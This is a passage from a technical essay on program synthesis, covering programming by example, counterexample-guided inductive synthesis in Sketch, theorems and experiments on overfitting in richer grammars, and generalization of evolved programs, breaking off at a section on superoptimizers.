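With max(x, y) and the grammar without a conditional, where every candidate has the form ax + by + c, the tool may report failure or return a wrong program, depending on which distinguishing input the solver happens to propose. Suppose the examples are that (3, 1) gives 3 and (0, 0) gives 0. The programs x and 3y both fit. If the solver proposes (1, 0), the oracle answers 1, and x is the only candidate that still fits. Step 5 then succeeds and the tool returns "return x", which is wrong whenever y is larger. If the solver proposes (0, 1) instead,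 the oracle again answers 1, but no integers a, b and c fit all three examples, so the tool reports failure.

For a spreadsheet, *Sciduction* notes that the oracle may be a human user. Each question then takes the user's time, and Gulwani objects that many would be pointless. To separate "any digit" from "any character" in the telephone pattern, the tool would have to ask about a string that isn't in the sheet. QuickCode avoids this by considering only the sheet's existing rows.

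A tool can also ask fewer questions by choosing rows that remove more programs. After the example "Invoice 2041 (2023)", the four programs in the table give three different outputs on the refund row, so at most two programs remain whatever the user answers. Either of the other rows could leave three. If the tool asks about the refund row and then about the row ending in "ref 9981", it reaches "text in parentheses" after two questions instead of three. Ten million programs would take about 24 questions if every answer removed half of them, so in practice a tool also needs to rank programs to decide which are worth separating.

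### Language models

A language model that writes code can replace both the grammar and the ranking. It can produce any program in a language such as Python, and it produces some programs much more often than others. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that the models of the time did badly when given only examples and no description of the task in words. Further training on synthetic problems greatly improved a model. To make these problems, they had a language model write programs and inputs in the style of a small set of seed problems, then ran the programs to get the outputs. The trained model wrote tens or hundreds of programs for each new problem. They discarded those that contradicted the examples and returned one of the rest at random.

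Li and Ellis tested the returned program on held-out inputs, which neither the model nor the filter had seen. With the largest trained model, the returned program was right on every held-out input for 82% of text-editing problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill in Excel for Mac. The model wrote at least one correct program for 88% of problems, so for 6% the tool returned a spurious program even though the model had written a correct one. The only published figure for FlashFill++, a later tool in the Flash Fill family, was that its set of programs contained a correct one for nearly 100% of problems, which doesn't measure how often a user would get a correct program.

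The model could also solve problems outside Flash Fill's grammar. Given that NY becomes "New York" and CA becomes "California", it wrote a table of American states, using knowledge that wasn't in the examples. But its accuracy depended on how closely the problems resembled its training problems. A smaller model trained on problems from one text-editing benchmark solved 76% of other problems from the same benchmark. When Li and Ellis trained it on an easier benchmark instead, it solved 59%. A search through a fixed grammar doesn't degrade in this way when the problems change, though a learned ranking might.

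Newer models are much stronger, but the 2026 results are for somewhat different tasks. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs in Datalog, a logic-based query language, from a description in words. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 75.7%, when it was also given one input-output example. Adding an example raised the six models' average score by about six or seven points. Without one, about a fifth of the programs compiled but computed the wrong relations. Symbolic synthesizers that learned from examples alone reached at most 36.0%, under rules that favoured them. These figures support the view that a description in words resolves much of what examples leave open, but they don't show how well the same models would do from examples alone.

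*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) comes closer to the original problem, and combines a language model with distinguishing inputs. It starts with the probabilities the model assigns to Python programs and updates them as new examples rule programs out. It chooses the next input to ask about by how much the answer should reveal. On CodeARC, a benchmark for this kind of task, the method was more accurate than the language model alone for most of the models tested, by up to 22 percentage points, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to programs did not match how often those programs were right, and this limited the method's accuracy. A tool that relies on such probabilities may choose a wrong program that looks common over a correct but unusual one that also fits the examples.

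## Counterexample-guided synthesis

A tool that works only from examples cannot check whether its top-ranked program is correct on other inputs. If the user also supplies a specification, the tool can search for inputs on which the program is wrong and add each one to its tests. This method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Armando Solar-Lezama and four colleagues introduced it in 2006, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, as the synthesis algorithm for the Sketch programming language. Solar-Lezama developed it further in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

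Solvers are bad at "for all" questions like whether there is a program that meets the specification for all inputs, so CEGIS alternates between two simpler questions that need only "there is". Fitzgerald writes the loop roughly as follows.

1. Start with a small test set, which can be a single random input.
2. Ask the solver for a program in the search space that meets the specification on every input in the test set. If there is none, report failure.
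3. Ask the solver for an input on which this program breaks the specification. If there is none, return the program.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the test set and go back to step 2.

The tests here are inputs without expected outputs, because the tool checks whatever the candidate returns against the specification.

### A run on max

Suppose the tool has the specification of max, uses the grammar with conditionals and starts with the input (3, 1).

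| Round | Test set | Program found in step 2 | Counterexample found in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | return x | (1, 4), where it returns 1 |
| 2 | (3, 1), (1, 4) | if x exceeds 2 return x, else y | (3, 7), where it returns 3 |
| 3 | (3, 1), (1, 4), (3, 7) | if x is at least y return x, else y | none |

In round 3, the solver searches for a pair on which the result is smaller than x, smaller than y, or equal to neither. If x is at least y, the result is x, which is at least as large as both. Otherwise the result is y, which is larger than x. No such pair exists, so the solver returns "unsat" and the tool outputs the program, which is correct on every pair of integers.

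The solver could instead have proposed "if y is at most 1 return x, else y", which also fits all three tests but returns 2 on (5, 2), so synthesis would have needed another round.

The programs in the first two rounds are spurious, and a harder problem can produce hundreds of them, but they only add to the running time, because the tool accepts a program only in step 3, which covers every input. In CEGIS, the test set only has to guide the search, whereas the tools of the previous sections needed one strong enough to exclude wrong programs. A wider search space can therefore slow CEGIS down but cannot make it return a wrong program, provided that the checker is sound, meaning that it reports "no such input" only when there is none, and that the specification captures what the user meant.

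If step 2 fails, that also proves that no program in the grammar is correct. In the grammar without the conditional, the tool might propose x, then x + y − 1, which gives 9 on (3, 7). No candidate then fits all three tests, so the tool reports that its grammar cannot express max. The method based on distinguishing inputs could instead give the incorrect program "return x".

### Sketches as search spaces

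In Sketch, the programmer defines the search space by writing a program with holes in it. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, gives the example of finding the lowest 0 in a 32-bit word, so that 01010011 becomes 00000100. A programmer may remember that the trick involves adding something, flipping the bits and combining two words, but not the details. The sketch is

NOT (x + ??) AND (x + ??),

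where each ?? is an unknown constant. For the specification, the programmer writes a slow, obvious version that inspects the bits one at a time. In less than a second, Sketch filled the holes with 0 and 1. Adding 1 to 01010011 gives 01010100, flipping the original gives 10101100, and the only 1 they share is the one in the right place.

Solar-Lezama then changed the slow version to find the lowest 1 and left the sketch unchanged. Sketch filled the holes with 2³² − 1 and 0, the first of which acts as −1 in 32-bit arithmetic. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill two 32-bit holes, too many to try one by one.

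Programmers can easily leave a necessary option out of a sketch. Solar-Lezama notes that in a sketch for reversing a linked list, they might forget to include the null pointer among the possible values. The tool then reports that no solution exists. This is safer than returning a wrong program, but it can be hard to work out which option is missing.

### Why the loop ends, and how soon

Each counterexample rules out at least the program it refutes, and it must be a new input because that program was right on all the earlier tests. The loop therefore can't produce more counterexamples than there are candidate programs or possible inputs, so it ends if either number is finite and the solver answers every query.

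If the sets of candidate programs and possible inputs are both infinite, the search may never end. In Solar-Lezama's example, the task is to find a single integer whose binary digit in place i is 0 when i is even and 1 when i is odd. With a test at i = 1, the tool might propose 2, which is 10 in binary. A counterexample at i = 3 leads to 10, which is 1010, and one at i = 5 leads to 42, which is 101010. No integer is correct, because every positive integer has a highest 1, but some integer always fits the tests so far. The search therefore continues forever without finding a solution or reporting that none exists.

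A synthesizer can also run forever when a correct program exists, by proposing longer and longer tables of answers for the inputs already in the test set. Trying programs in order of size prevents this if the grammar has finitely many building blocks. Only finitely many programs are then no longer than the shortest correct one, and each failed round rules out at least one of them.

These bounds are far too large to explain why CEGIS works in practice. Solar-Lezama mentions sketches with more than 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill the holes and up to 2¹²⁸ inputs. He relies instead on what he calls the bounded observation hypothesis, which holds that a few well-chosen inputs are usually enough to exclude every wrong program in a sketch. For example, code that removes an element from a doubly linked list has to handle the ordinary case, an element in the middle, and only a few awkward ones, such as the head,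 the tail, and the only element. A program that handles all of these probably handles every input.

He tested this on 30 sketches. Four that he reports in detail averaged between 4 and 15 rounds each. The solver's random choices made little difference, with a standard deviation above four rounds for only three of the 30 sketches. The number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidate programs, by about one round for every 15 doublings. This relationship accounted for two-thirds of the variation. As with random tests, each counterexample removes a large share of the remaining candidates, so a few are enough even for a vast search space. On this trend, a space of 2³⁰⁰ distinct programs would take about 22 rounds.

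The hypothesis fails when each input provides separate information. One sketch was a table of sums of two 4-bit numbers, with every entry left blank. Each test determined only one entry, so the tool needed as many rounds as there are inputs.

The largest case he reports is the encryption standard AES. The sketch left 1,024 table entries of 32 bits each for the tool to find, and the specification was a direct transcription of the published standard. The tool needed 655 rounds, so it must have produced roughly 650 wrong sets of tables before the right one, and each test settled about 50 of the 32,768 unknown bits on average. The run took 79 minutes, 66 of them spent checking candidates. The finished code took about 8% longer to run than the hand-optimized version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

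Some solvers accept "there is a program such that for all inputs" as one formula, so they don't need the question to be split. Solar-Lezama gave four of his problems to two such solvers, each the winner of an annual competition. The 2006 winner took 94 seconds on the easiest problem, which Sketch solved in 0.1 seconds, and solved none of the others. The 2008 winner was about as fast as Sketch on the two easier problems and ran out of memory on the two harder ones. Solar-Lezama doesn't expect CEGIS to outperform such solvers on arbitrary formulas of this kind, but it does on sketches because a few inputs are enough there.

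### Which counterexamples help

A wrong program usually has many counterexamples, and which one the tool gets depends on the solver's internal methods. Jha and Seshia examined whether some kinds of counterexample let a tool solve problems that others don't in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), and extended the analysis in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015).

In this model, a program is a set of behaviours, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A candidate is wrong if it allows a behaviour that the specification forbids, and any such behaviour is a counterexample. The tool also receives an endless stream of allowed behaviours. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right set and never changes its answer afterwards, even if it cannot tell that it has finished. The table compares three restricted checkers with one that may return any counterexample.

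| The checker returns | Practice it resembles | Power if the tool has unlimited memory | Power if the tool has limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest counterexample | Checkers that look for short, readable failures | The same | The same |
| Only counterexamples below a fixed size | Bounded checking | Less | Less |
| Only counterexamples smaller than the largest allowed behaviour seen so far | Simulating a system no longer than its known good runs | Less | Neither more nor less: each succeeds where the other fails |

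The smallest counterexample adds no power because the tool can find it from any counterexample c. The tool submits a candidate containing only the behaviour 0, then one containing only 1, and so on up to c, and notes the first one that the checker rejects. The theorem doesn't cover speed. Small counterexamples might still reduce the number of rounds, but Jha and Seshia leave that question open.

The loss of power in the other two rows is easiest to see when the specification allows either every number up to some limit or every number without limit. From a stream of allowed numbers such as 3, 7, 2 and 9, the tool can never determine whether there is a limit. With an unrestricted checker, it proposes "no limit". If the checker returns a forbidden number, there is a limit, and the tool eventually finds it by tracking the largest allowed number seen. A checker that only searches below 1,000 finds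 no counterexample to "no limit" when the real limit is 5,000. A checker that only searches below the largest allowed number seen finds none either, since every number there is allowed. Jha and Seshia's own examples omit the "no limit" case, and the stream alone is then enough to find the limit, but adding that case repairs the proofs.

Oddly, the table shows that a tool with limited memory can solve some problems using a checker that looks only below the largest allowed behaviour seen, but can't solve them using an unrestricted checker. When the restricted checker finds no counterexample, the tool gains information about how large the earlier examples were, which it hasn't stored. A tool that stored the size of the largest example could get the same help from an unrestricted checker, so the advantage probably matters little in practice.

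For finite search spaces, Jha and Seshia give the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of examples a synthesizer needs. The teaching dimension is the number of tests a helpful teacher needs to distinguish the hardest-to-identify program from all the others. It can be almost as large as the search space. Suppose the candidates are "always return 0" and, for each of n inputs, a program that returns 1 on that input and 0 elsewhere. Singling out "always return 0" takes all n tests, because each test rules out only one other candidate.

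That bound holds only if the tests alone must identify the correct program. In this example, a CEGIS tool that first proposes "always return 0" needs at most one counterexample, because the checker either confirms the guess or returns the one input where the answer is 1. In the run on max, the tool also stopped before its tests had ruled out every other candidate.

They also prove that reaching the answer with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Each test rules out some wrong programs, and choosing the fewest tests that together rule out every wrong program is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Tools therefore take whatever counterexample the solver returns.

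### How a wrong program still gets accepted

Sketch uses a bounded checker. According to *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, an integer input to a Sketch test is a 5-bit number by default, so the tool checks only the values 0 to 31. In his experiments, Solar-Lezama checked most programs that work on integers only for inputs from 0 to 8. All the programs that passed were correct in general, but he had to examine them by hand to establish this.

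Such a check can miss errors, as the sketch for the lowest 1 in a word shows. If the checker tried only the numbers 0 to 31, it would also accept the constants 31 and 0, which give NOT (x + 31) AND x. For those inputs, the last five bits of x + 31 are the same as those of x − 1, and x has no 1s above its last five bits, so the result is correct. At x = 32, the program returns 0 instead of 32. Sketch avoided this error because the programmer had declared the input as a 32-bit word, and the checker can cover every 32-bit word.

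Fitzgerald runs into the same problem when he speeds up his synthesizer by searching for 8-bit programs first. A program that is correct at 8 bits is often, but not always, correct at 32, and constants are a common cause of failure. His tool therefore checks each 8-bit program at 16 and 32 bits before accepting it, and if a check fails, it continues the search at that width.

Sketch has a similar limit on loops. It copies the loop body a fixed number of times and treats any run that needs more copies as an error. This rule alone lets no wrong program through, but it makes correct programs fail on large inputs, so the programmer has to exclude those inputs. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* describes a loop that runs N times and that Sketch unrolls five times. The programmer adds the assumption that N is less than 5, so nothing checks the program for N of 5 or more.

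Solar-Lezama's sketch of Karatsuba's method, which multiplies large numbers using three big multiplications instead of four, was checked only on numbers of four digits, with two bits per digit. The formula his article prints for the finished method is wrong for most numbers, presumably because a misprint put a plus sign where a minus belongs. As printed, it correctly gives 121 for 11 × 11, but it gives 196 for 12 × 13 instead of 156.

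A second way to accept a wrong program is to treat a checker's failure to find a counterexample as proof that the program is correct. Jha and Seshia distinguish checkers that can confirm correctness from those that can only report that they found no counterexample. They include the weaker kind because some CEGIS tools have no stronger checker. Their example is a 2013 tool by Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia that infers requirements from models of control systems, where no algorithm can settle every check. Any counterexample it reports is genuine, but it can miss one, so the requirement it returns may still be false. Solar-Lezama likewise points out that CEGIS can use automated test generation as its checker, and a program accepted that way has only passed more tests.

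A time limit has the same effect if the tool counts a timeout as success. Checks are most likely to reach the limit late in the run, when the candidates are nearly right. In the AES run, the last ten checks took 50 seconds each on average, up from about five seconds for the earlier ones, even though Solar-Lezama had switched to a solver that was better at hard problems. Much of that time may have gone on the final proof. Still, a tool that stopped each check after 30 seconds and accepted the candidate could have returned tables with a few wrong entries. Timeouts are harmless if they affect only the search for a better program. On two of Fitzgerald's benchmark problems, his one-hour limit ran out after the tool had found a correct program, so only the claim that it was the shortest remained unproved.

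The specification can also leave out something the user cares about. One of Solar-Lezama's sketches specifies a linear function of x and y that is at least 2x + y and at most 2x + y + 2. Sketch returned 2x + y, but 2x + y + 1 and 2x + y + 2 also meet the specification. If the programmer wanted one of those, Sketch has proved that the wrong program meets the specification.

In his hash table example, the omission affects speed. A hash table stores each item in a slot chosen by a function of its key, and it gives correct answers whatever that function is. A specification that covers only the answers therefore allows a function that puts every item in the same slot, which makes the table as slow as a plain list.

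Specifications that only forbid things are especially easy to satisfy. In Jha and Seshia's model, the specification lists the permitted behaviours, and a program that shows only some of them, or none, also meets it. For example, a queue that never accepts an item satisfies a specification that only forbids returning items in the wrong order. Synthesizers usually deal with this by adding examples of behaviour the program must show, but these are again a finite list of tests.

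## Richer grammars and overfitting: theorems and experiments

A wider search space can slow CEGIS without making it return a wrong program. Padhi and colleagues measured the slowdown and asked how much of it comes from spurious programs. They call the problem overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting training data but failing on new data. They proved theorems about when it must occur and tested two ways to reduce it.

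### Counting the spurious programs

Their measure, the potential for overfitting, is written Ω (omega). For a given specification, grammar and set of examples, Ω is the number of expressions in the grammar that fit every example but violate the specification. For max and the 256 conditional candidates, Ω was 59 after the first two tests and 1 after the third. When Ω is 0, every expression that fits the examples is correct, so the tool can return any of them.

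Adding expressions to a grammar cannot lower Ω. An expression counts towards Ω if it fits the examples but violates the specification, and neither condition depends on the grammar. Every spurious expression in the smaller grammar is therefore also spurious in the larger one.

The theorem applies only when one grammar contains the other. Swapping one building block for another could raise or lower Ω. Ω also counts expressions, not functions, so x and x + 0 count separately. If both grammars allow sums of any length, a single spurious program usually has infinitely many variants, so Ω is infinite for both and comparing them is uninformative, although the same proof works for expressions up to any fixed size. Because Ω is a count rather than a probability, it can rise while a correct answer becomes more likely, as with max.

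### When some problem must need many examples

Padhi and colleagues call a problem m-learnable by a tool if some checker lets the tool reach a correct program after at most m counterexamples. This standard is generous because the checker can be as helpful as possible, but it requires the program to be exactly right. The theory behind the Occam bound requires success on almost any random sample but tolerates a small error rate.

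Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and |Y| the number of possible outputs, both finite, and let m be less than |X|. Let T be the number of ordered lists of at most m counterexamples with different inputs, which is the sum of |X|!/(|X| − i)! × |Y|ⁱ for i from 0 to m. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if a grammar expresses more than T functions, then for every CEGIS tool some problem has a solution in the grammar that the tool cannot reach within m counterexamples but some other tool can.

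The proof assumes that the tool is deterministic, so its next proposal depends only on the counterexamples it has received. Within m counterexamples it can propose at most T functions. If the grammar can express more than T functions, there is a function f that the tool does not propose within that limit, whichever counterexamples the checker returns. The hard problem has the specification "agree with f on every input". A tool that always proposes f first solves it immediately.

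The theorem on overfitting compares the number of functions with the number of possible example sets. To build a set of m examples, we choose m of the |X| inputs and give each of them one of the |Y| outputs. The number of sets is therefore

|X|! × |Y|ᵐ / (m! × (|X| − m)!).

If a grammar expresses more functions than this, then for some problem it can solve, Ω is above 0 whichever m examples the tool receives. To see why, suppose that every function fit some set of m examples that no other function in the grammar fits. Two functions could not share such a set, so there would be at least as many sets as functions. But there are more functions than sets, so some function f has no such set. When f is the right answer, any m examples leave at least one wrong function that also fits.

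There are 2⁴ = 16 functions from four possible inputs to two possible outputs. The last column of the table is for a grammar that expresses all 16.

| Examples, m | Sets of m examples | Lists of at most m counterexamples, T | Wrong functions that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 24 | 57 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 249 | 1 |

For m = 1, the formula gives 24 × 2/(1 × 6) = 8 sets, matching a direct count of four inputs with two outputs each. A grammar that expresses nine or more of the 16 functions therefore includes at least one function that no single example can identify. With ten or more, every tool fails to learn some function from a single counterexample.

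Neither theorem applies for m = 2 or m = 3, because no grammar can express more than 16 functions here. The last column shows that overfitting remains possible until the examples cover all four inputs, so the theorems' conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. Even for m = 1, they are stricter than they need to be. A counterexample has to contradict the tool's first guess, and with two possible outputs there is only one way to do that on each input. So only four first counterexamples are possible, the tool can reach at most five functions, and a grammar that can express six functions is enough to defeat it.

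Padhi and colleagues also remark that if a grammar expresses every function, some problem requires all |X| examples. With four inputs, this doesn't follow from the count, since m = 3 would take more than 249 functions. But an unhelpful checker can still force the tool to use all four. After each guess, the checker picks an input that isn't yet in the test set and gives the opposite of the guess's output as the correct one. Some function in the grammar always matches all the checker's answers, so the tool needs four counterexamples.

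For a realistic case with one 32-bit input and one 32-bit output, there are about 2⁶¹⁸ sets of ten examples. A sketch with 20 unknown 32-bit constants has 2⁶⁴⁰ fillings, so if each filling computed a different function, at least one function would need more than ten examples, though the theorem doesn't show whether that function would be useful.

Padhi and colleagues extend both theorems to infinitely many inputs, but the extended versions require a grammar that can express uncountably many functions. Ordinary grammars can't, because they build finite expressions from a countable list of symbols. The extended theorems therefore don't apply to grammars over unbounded integers, including the ones in their own experiments. Overfitting is still inevitable there, because a grammar with equality tests and logical connectives lets us change a correct condition so that it is wrong on one untested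 input but still fits every test, however many there are.

### Five tools and six grammars

The experiments used 180 problems that involve finding a loop invariant. A loop invariant is a condition that is true when a loop starts, stays true after each pass, and implies the desired result when the loop ends. Finding one is often the hard part of proving that a program with a loop is correct. The problems included all 127 from the invariant category of a 2018 synthesis competition, and others from a software verification competition and earlier papers.

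Padhi and colleagues ran five tools on each problem with six grammars and a 30-minute limit per run. One tool was based on Sketch, one searched at random, and the others combined enumeration or logical solving with further techniques. As the grammar got richer, every tool failed on more problems that it had solved with a simpler grammar. When Padhi and colleagues added multiplication by a constant, the solver CVC4 failed on 21 problems that it could solve with a simpler grammar. Eighteen of those were solvable with comparisons alone.

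A larger grammar takes longer to search even if no spurious program comes up, so these failures don't prove overfitting. To separate the effect of overfitting from that of the longer search, Padhi and colleagues recorded every round of LoopInvGen, a tool that three of them built. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars. In 65% of the pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower.

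| Number of rounds with the richer grammar | Share of the slower pairs |
|---|---|
| More | 27% |
| The same | 67% |
| Fewer | 6% |

The richer grammar needed extra rounds, meaning that the tool proposed more spurious candidates, in a little over a quarter of the slowdowns. Most of the slowdowns therefore came from searching a larger space between counterexamples. When the richer grammar did need more rounds, it was also slower in 79% of pairs. Together these percentages imply that it needed more rounds in about 22% of all pairs. The comparison leaves out failed runs, because nobody knows how many rounds they would have needed, so it probably misses some of the worst cases.

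The problem fib_19 shows what the extra rounds look like. The program starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m is between 0 and n. While x is less than n, it adds 1 to x, then adds 1 to y if the new x is greater than m. The task is to prove that y equals n at the end. With n = 5 and m = 2, y stays at 2 while x counts up to 2, and then both count up to 5.

| Grammar | What it adds to the one above | Rounds | Time |
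|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Tests of equality, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | No solution | |
| Intervals | Less than, greater than | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of two expressions | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | Division and remainder | 88 | 68.0 s |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars: y ≤ n, y ≥ x, and either y = m or both x ≥ m and x ≥ y. The Intervals grammar can express this invariant because it uses only comparisons, so the arithmetic in the richer grammars only added incorrect candidates.

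LoopInvGen builds its invariant from smaller conditions, each of which has to fit the states seen so far. In round 28 with the Peano grammar, it proposed "y = 1, or y = 0, or m < 1, or x²y > 1". This is false when x = 0 and y = m = 2, a possible starting state for the loop, so it cannot be part of any invariant. By round 57, the Polyhedra run had found the last clause of the final answer, while the Peano run was trying a condition that included (m − n)(x − y) = 1.

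The extra time came mostly from slower rounds. From Intervals to Peano, the number of rounds rose 4.6-fold, while the average time per round rose about 46-fold. Each additional counterexample takes longer to handle in a rich grammar because the tool has to repeat a much larger search.

In all these runs, a checker rejected the spurious candidates, so no tool accepted a wrong invariant. Overfitting did slow the tools and left some problems unsolved at the 30-minute limit.

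### Searching smaller grammars first

Because Ω can only grow with the grammar, a search in a smaller grammar has no more spurious programs to work through than a search in a larger one. But nobody knows in advance which grammar is just large enough. PLearn, the simpler of the two remedies that Padhi and colleagues propose, tries several at once. For a problem with the Polyhedra grammar, it runs four copies of the same tool in parallel, one each for Equalities, Intervals, Octagons and Polyhedra, and returns the first solution that any copy finds. Any such solution is valid because every expression in a smaller grammar also belongs to the larger one. One copy always searches the full grammar, so PLearn can lose solutions only because the copies compete for processors and memory.

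Without PLearn, every tool's failures fell at first as the grammar grew, because more problems became expressible, and then rose. With PLearn, the tools failed less often at a given level, and their failures tended to keep falling as the grammar grew. PLearn works with any tool, since it only changes the grammars the tool receives, but it takes a lot of computation. SketchAC, the tool based on Sketch, starts nine threads, so six copies would start 54 on a test machine with eight cores. The copies also repeat each other's work, since all six grammars contain every expression in the Equalities grammar.

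Hybrid enumeration removes the repetition by searching all the grammars in one thread. An ordinary enumerator lists expressions by size, but this one uses a table with a row for each grammar and a column for each size, and starts with the cells likely to contain the fewest expressions. It estimates the number of expressions in a cell roughly, as the number of building blocks in the grammar raised to the power of the size. If the small grammar has five building blocks and the large one has ten, the estimate is 5⁴ = 625 for size 4 in the small grammar and 10³ = 1,000 for size 3 in the large one. The tool therefore tries the small grammar's four-part expressions before the large grammar's three-part ones.

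Each expression goes into the row of the smallest grammar that contains it. To fill a cell, the tool applies an operator to smaller expressions it has already stored, and keeps only combinations in which the operator or at least one argument is new to that row's grammar. It therefore builds every expression up to the size limit exactly once.

Padhi and colleagues changed only the enumerator inside LoopInvGen, replacing it with this one. Failures now fell as the grammar grew, much as they did with PLearn, and the median running time stayed between 0.97 and 1.04 times that of the original. For the Peano grammar, PLearn's median total running time across all its copies was 5.49 times as high. They then compared the new version with a tuned version of LoopInvGen that had won the invariant category of the 2018 competition.

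| | Problems solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 winner | 115 | 2,191 s |
| LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration | 117 | 429 s |

No entrant in the competition had solved the two additional problems. The gain is convincing for integer invariants, where researchers had already defined a standard series of nested grammars. Padhi and colleagues left out the competition's other categories because those problems either had no checker or needed someone to design the smaller grammars by hand.

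The staged search of Quinlan and Cameron-Jones could stop too early at a wrong rule, but a CEGIS tool stops only when the checker finds no counterexample. Widening the search in stages can also help without a checker. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh on programming by example, in which searching increasingly expressive grammars took significantly fewer examples to find programs that were right on new data. Ω doesn't apply to programming by example, since the examples are the whole specification.

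### Without a checker: evolved programs

A solver protects against spurious programs only if its constraints go beyond the tests. Some program repair tools use symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of particular values, to turn a test suite into logical constraints, and then synthesize a patch that provably satisfies them. Because the constraints come from a finite list of tests, the patch can still be wrong on other inputs. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied such tools on two sets of faulty programs and found that they overfit, as do repair tools that generate and test patches.

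Genetic programming searches without a solver. It keeps a population of programs, scores each one on a set of training cases, and creates the next generation by making random changes to the better ones. It usually stops when a program passes every training case. Researchers then run these programs on held-out cases, which the search did not use, to estimate how often they are spurious.

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) measures overfitting in PushGP, a system that evolves programs in Push, a language where any sequence of instructions runs without a syntax error. Earlier experiments had attempted each of 24 problems from introductory programming courses 100 times and produced about 900 programs that passed all their training cases. Only 65% of these also passed the held-out cases. For a problem called Super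 Anagrams, none of the 14 programs that passed the training cases passed the held-out cases.

Programs evolved by PushGP usually contain pieces that can be removed without changing what the program does. Helmuth and colleagues shortened each program by deleting randomly chosen pieces. They kept a deletion if the errors on the training cases stayed the same, and undid it otherwise. They repeated this 10,000 times, which takes as many program evaluations as ten generations of a population of 1,000. The table combines five versions of the procedure, with 100 attempts per program for each version.

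| Original program | Simplified program passes the held-out cases | Simplified program fails some |
|---|---|---|
| Failed some held-out cases | 53,787 | 102,617 |
| Passed all held-out cases | 289,265 | 3,735 |

Simplification corrected about 34% of the spurious programs and broke just over 1% of the good ones, which raised the overall share that passed from 65% to 76%. Most programs shrank to half their size or less. The spurious programs that became correct were mainly those reduced to fewer than about 25 instructions and blocks. The five versions did not differ significantly in how often their results passed.

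This works because the procedure preserves a program's behaviour only on the training cases. An algebraic simplification, such as replacing x + 0 with x, gives the same output on every input, so it can't turn a spurious program into a correct one. Random deletion can fix or break a program's behaviour on any untested input. One program for a problem called Double Letters passed the held-out cases, but only 37 of the 100 versions that one procedure produced from it still did.

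Deletion had the opposite effect in Kali, the repair tool that passes a test suite by removing functionality, probably because Kali deletes code that people wrote. Such code usually has a purpose even when no test reaches it. In an evolved program, the code that the training cases don't constrain got there by chance, and on a new input it is more likely to cause an error than to prevent one. A superoptimizer's target is more like the programs Kali starts from than the ones PushGP evolves, so the PushGP figures are no reason to trust the shortest rewrite.

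Later work also found that shorter programs generalized better. In *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018), across 18 solved benchmark problems, an average of 79.9% of the programs that passed the training cases generalized perfectly, compared with 84.3% of the simplified programs at the end of each run. When the experimenters kept only the runs that reached the smallest program size found, all of the programs generalized. Using this in practice would mean running the search many times and taking the shortest result, which requires far more computing than simplifying a single program. The experiment also doesn't rule out problems where the shortest passing program omits a rare case.

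*Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) offers weaker evidence from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that matches numerical data. On three problems that its method could not solve, ordinary polynomials fitted the training range well, and on two of these the evolved formulas had errors about ten times as large. Yet the poorer fit seemed to help the evolved formulas extrapolate to inputs between 5 and 10. None of these formulas was exactly right, so the result concerns the size of errors, not whether a program is correct.

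The number of training cases matters as well. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* compares PushGP with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on 25 programming tasks with 100 attempts each. An attempt succeeded only if the program passed its training cases and 2,000 held-out ones. The table shows how many tasks each method solved at least once.

| Method | 200 training cases | 50 training cases |
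|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples and a description in words | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |

Only the methods that relied entirely on examples lost tasks. However, the figures don't isolate overfitting, because an attempt also fails if the program never passes the training cases, and with fewer cases evolution has less information about which programs are worth keeping. The effect also varied by task. PushGP's successes fell from 19 to 6 on Find Pair but rose from 0 to 15 on Square Digits.

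A program can pass the held-out cases and still be wrong. A program that is wrong on one random input in 10,000 passes 2,000 random cases about 82% of the time, so some of the programs that these studies count as successes are probably spurious too. The benchmark puts its deliberately chosen edge cases in the training set and draws the held-out cases at random, so the held-out cases are unlikely to catch errors in rare situations that the edge cases missed.

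When evolution builds a circuit with n yes-or-no inputs, the training set can be the complete truth table, which lists the right output for all 2ⁿ input combinations. Ω is then 0, and any circuit that passes is correct. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026) analyses how long evolution takes to find such circuits, and its theory covers only the complete table. At 30 inputs the table has more than a billion rows, and evolution would have to run every candidate on all of them. For large n, practitioners therefore save time by scoring candidates on a random sample of rows, then estimate the error of the result on a second, independent sample.

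## Exhaustive superoptimizers that relied on tests

A superoptimizer can run its target program on any input to get the correct output, so it can generate as many tests as it needs. The earliest superoptimizers relied only on these tests and a person reading the result to catch spurious programs.

### Massalin's tool

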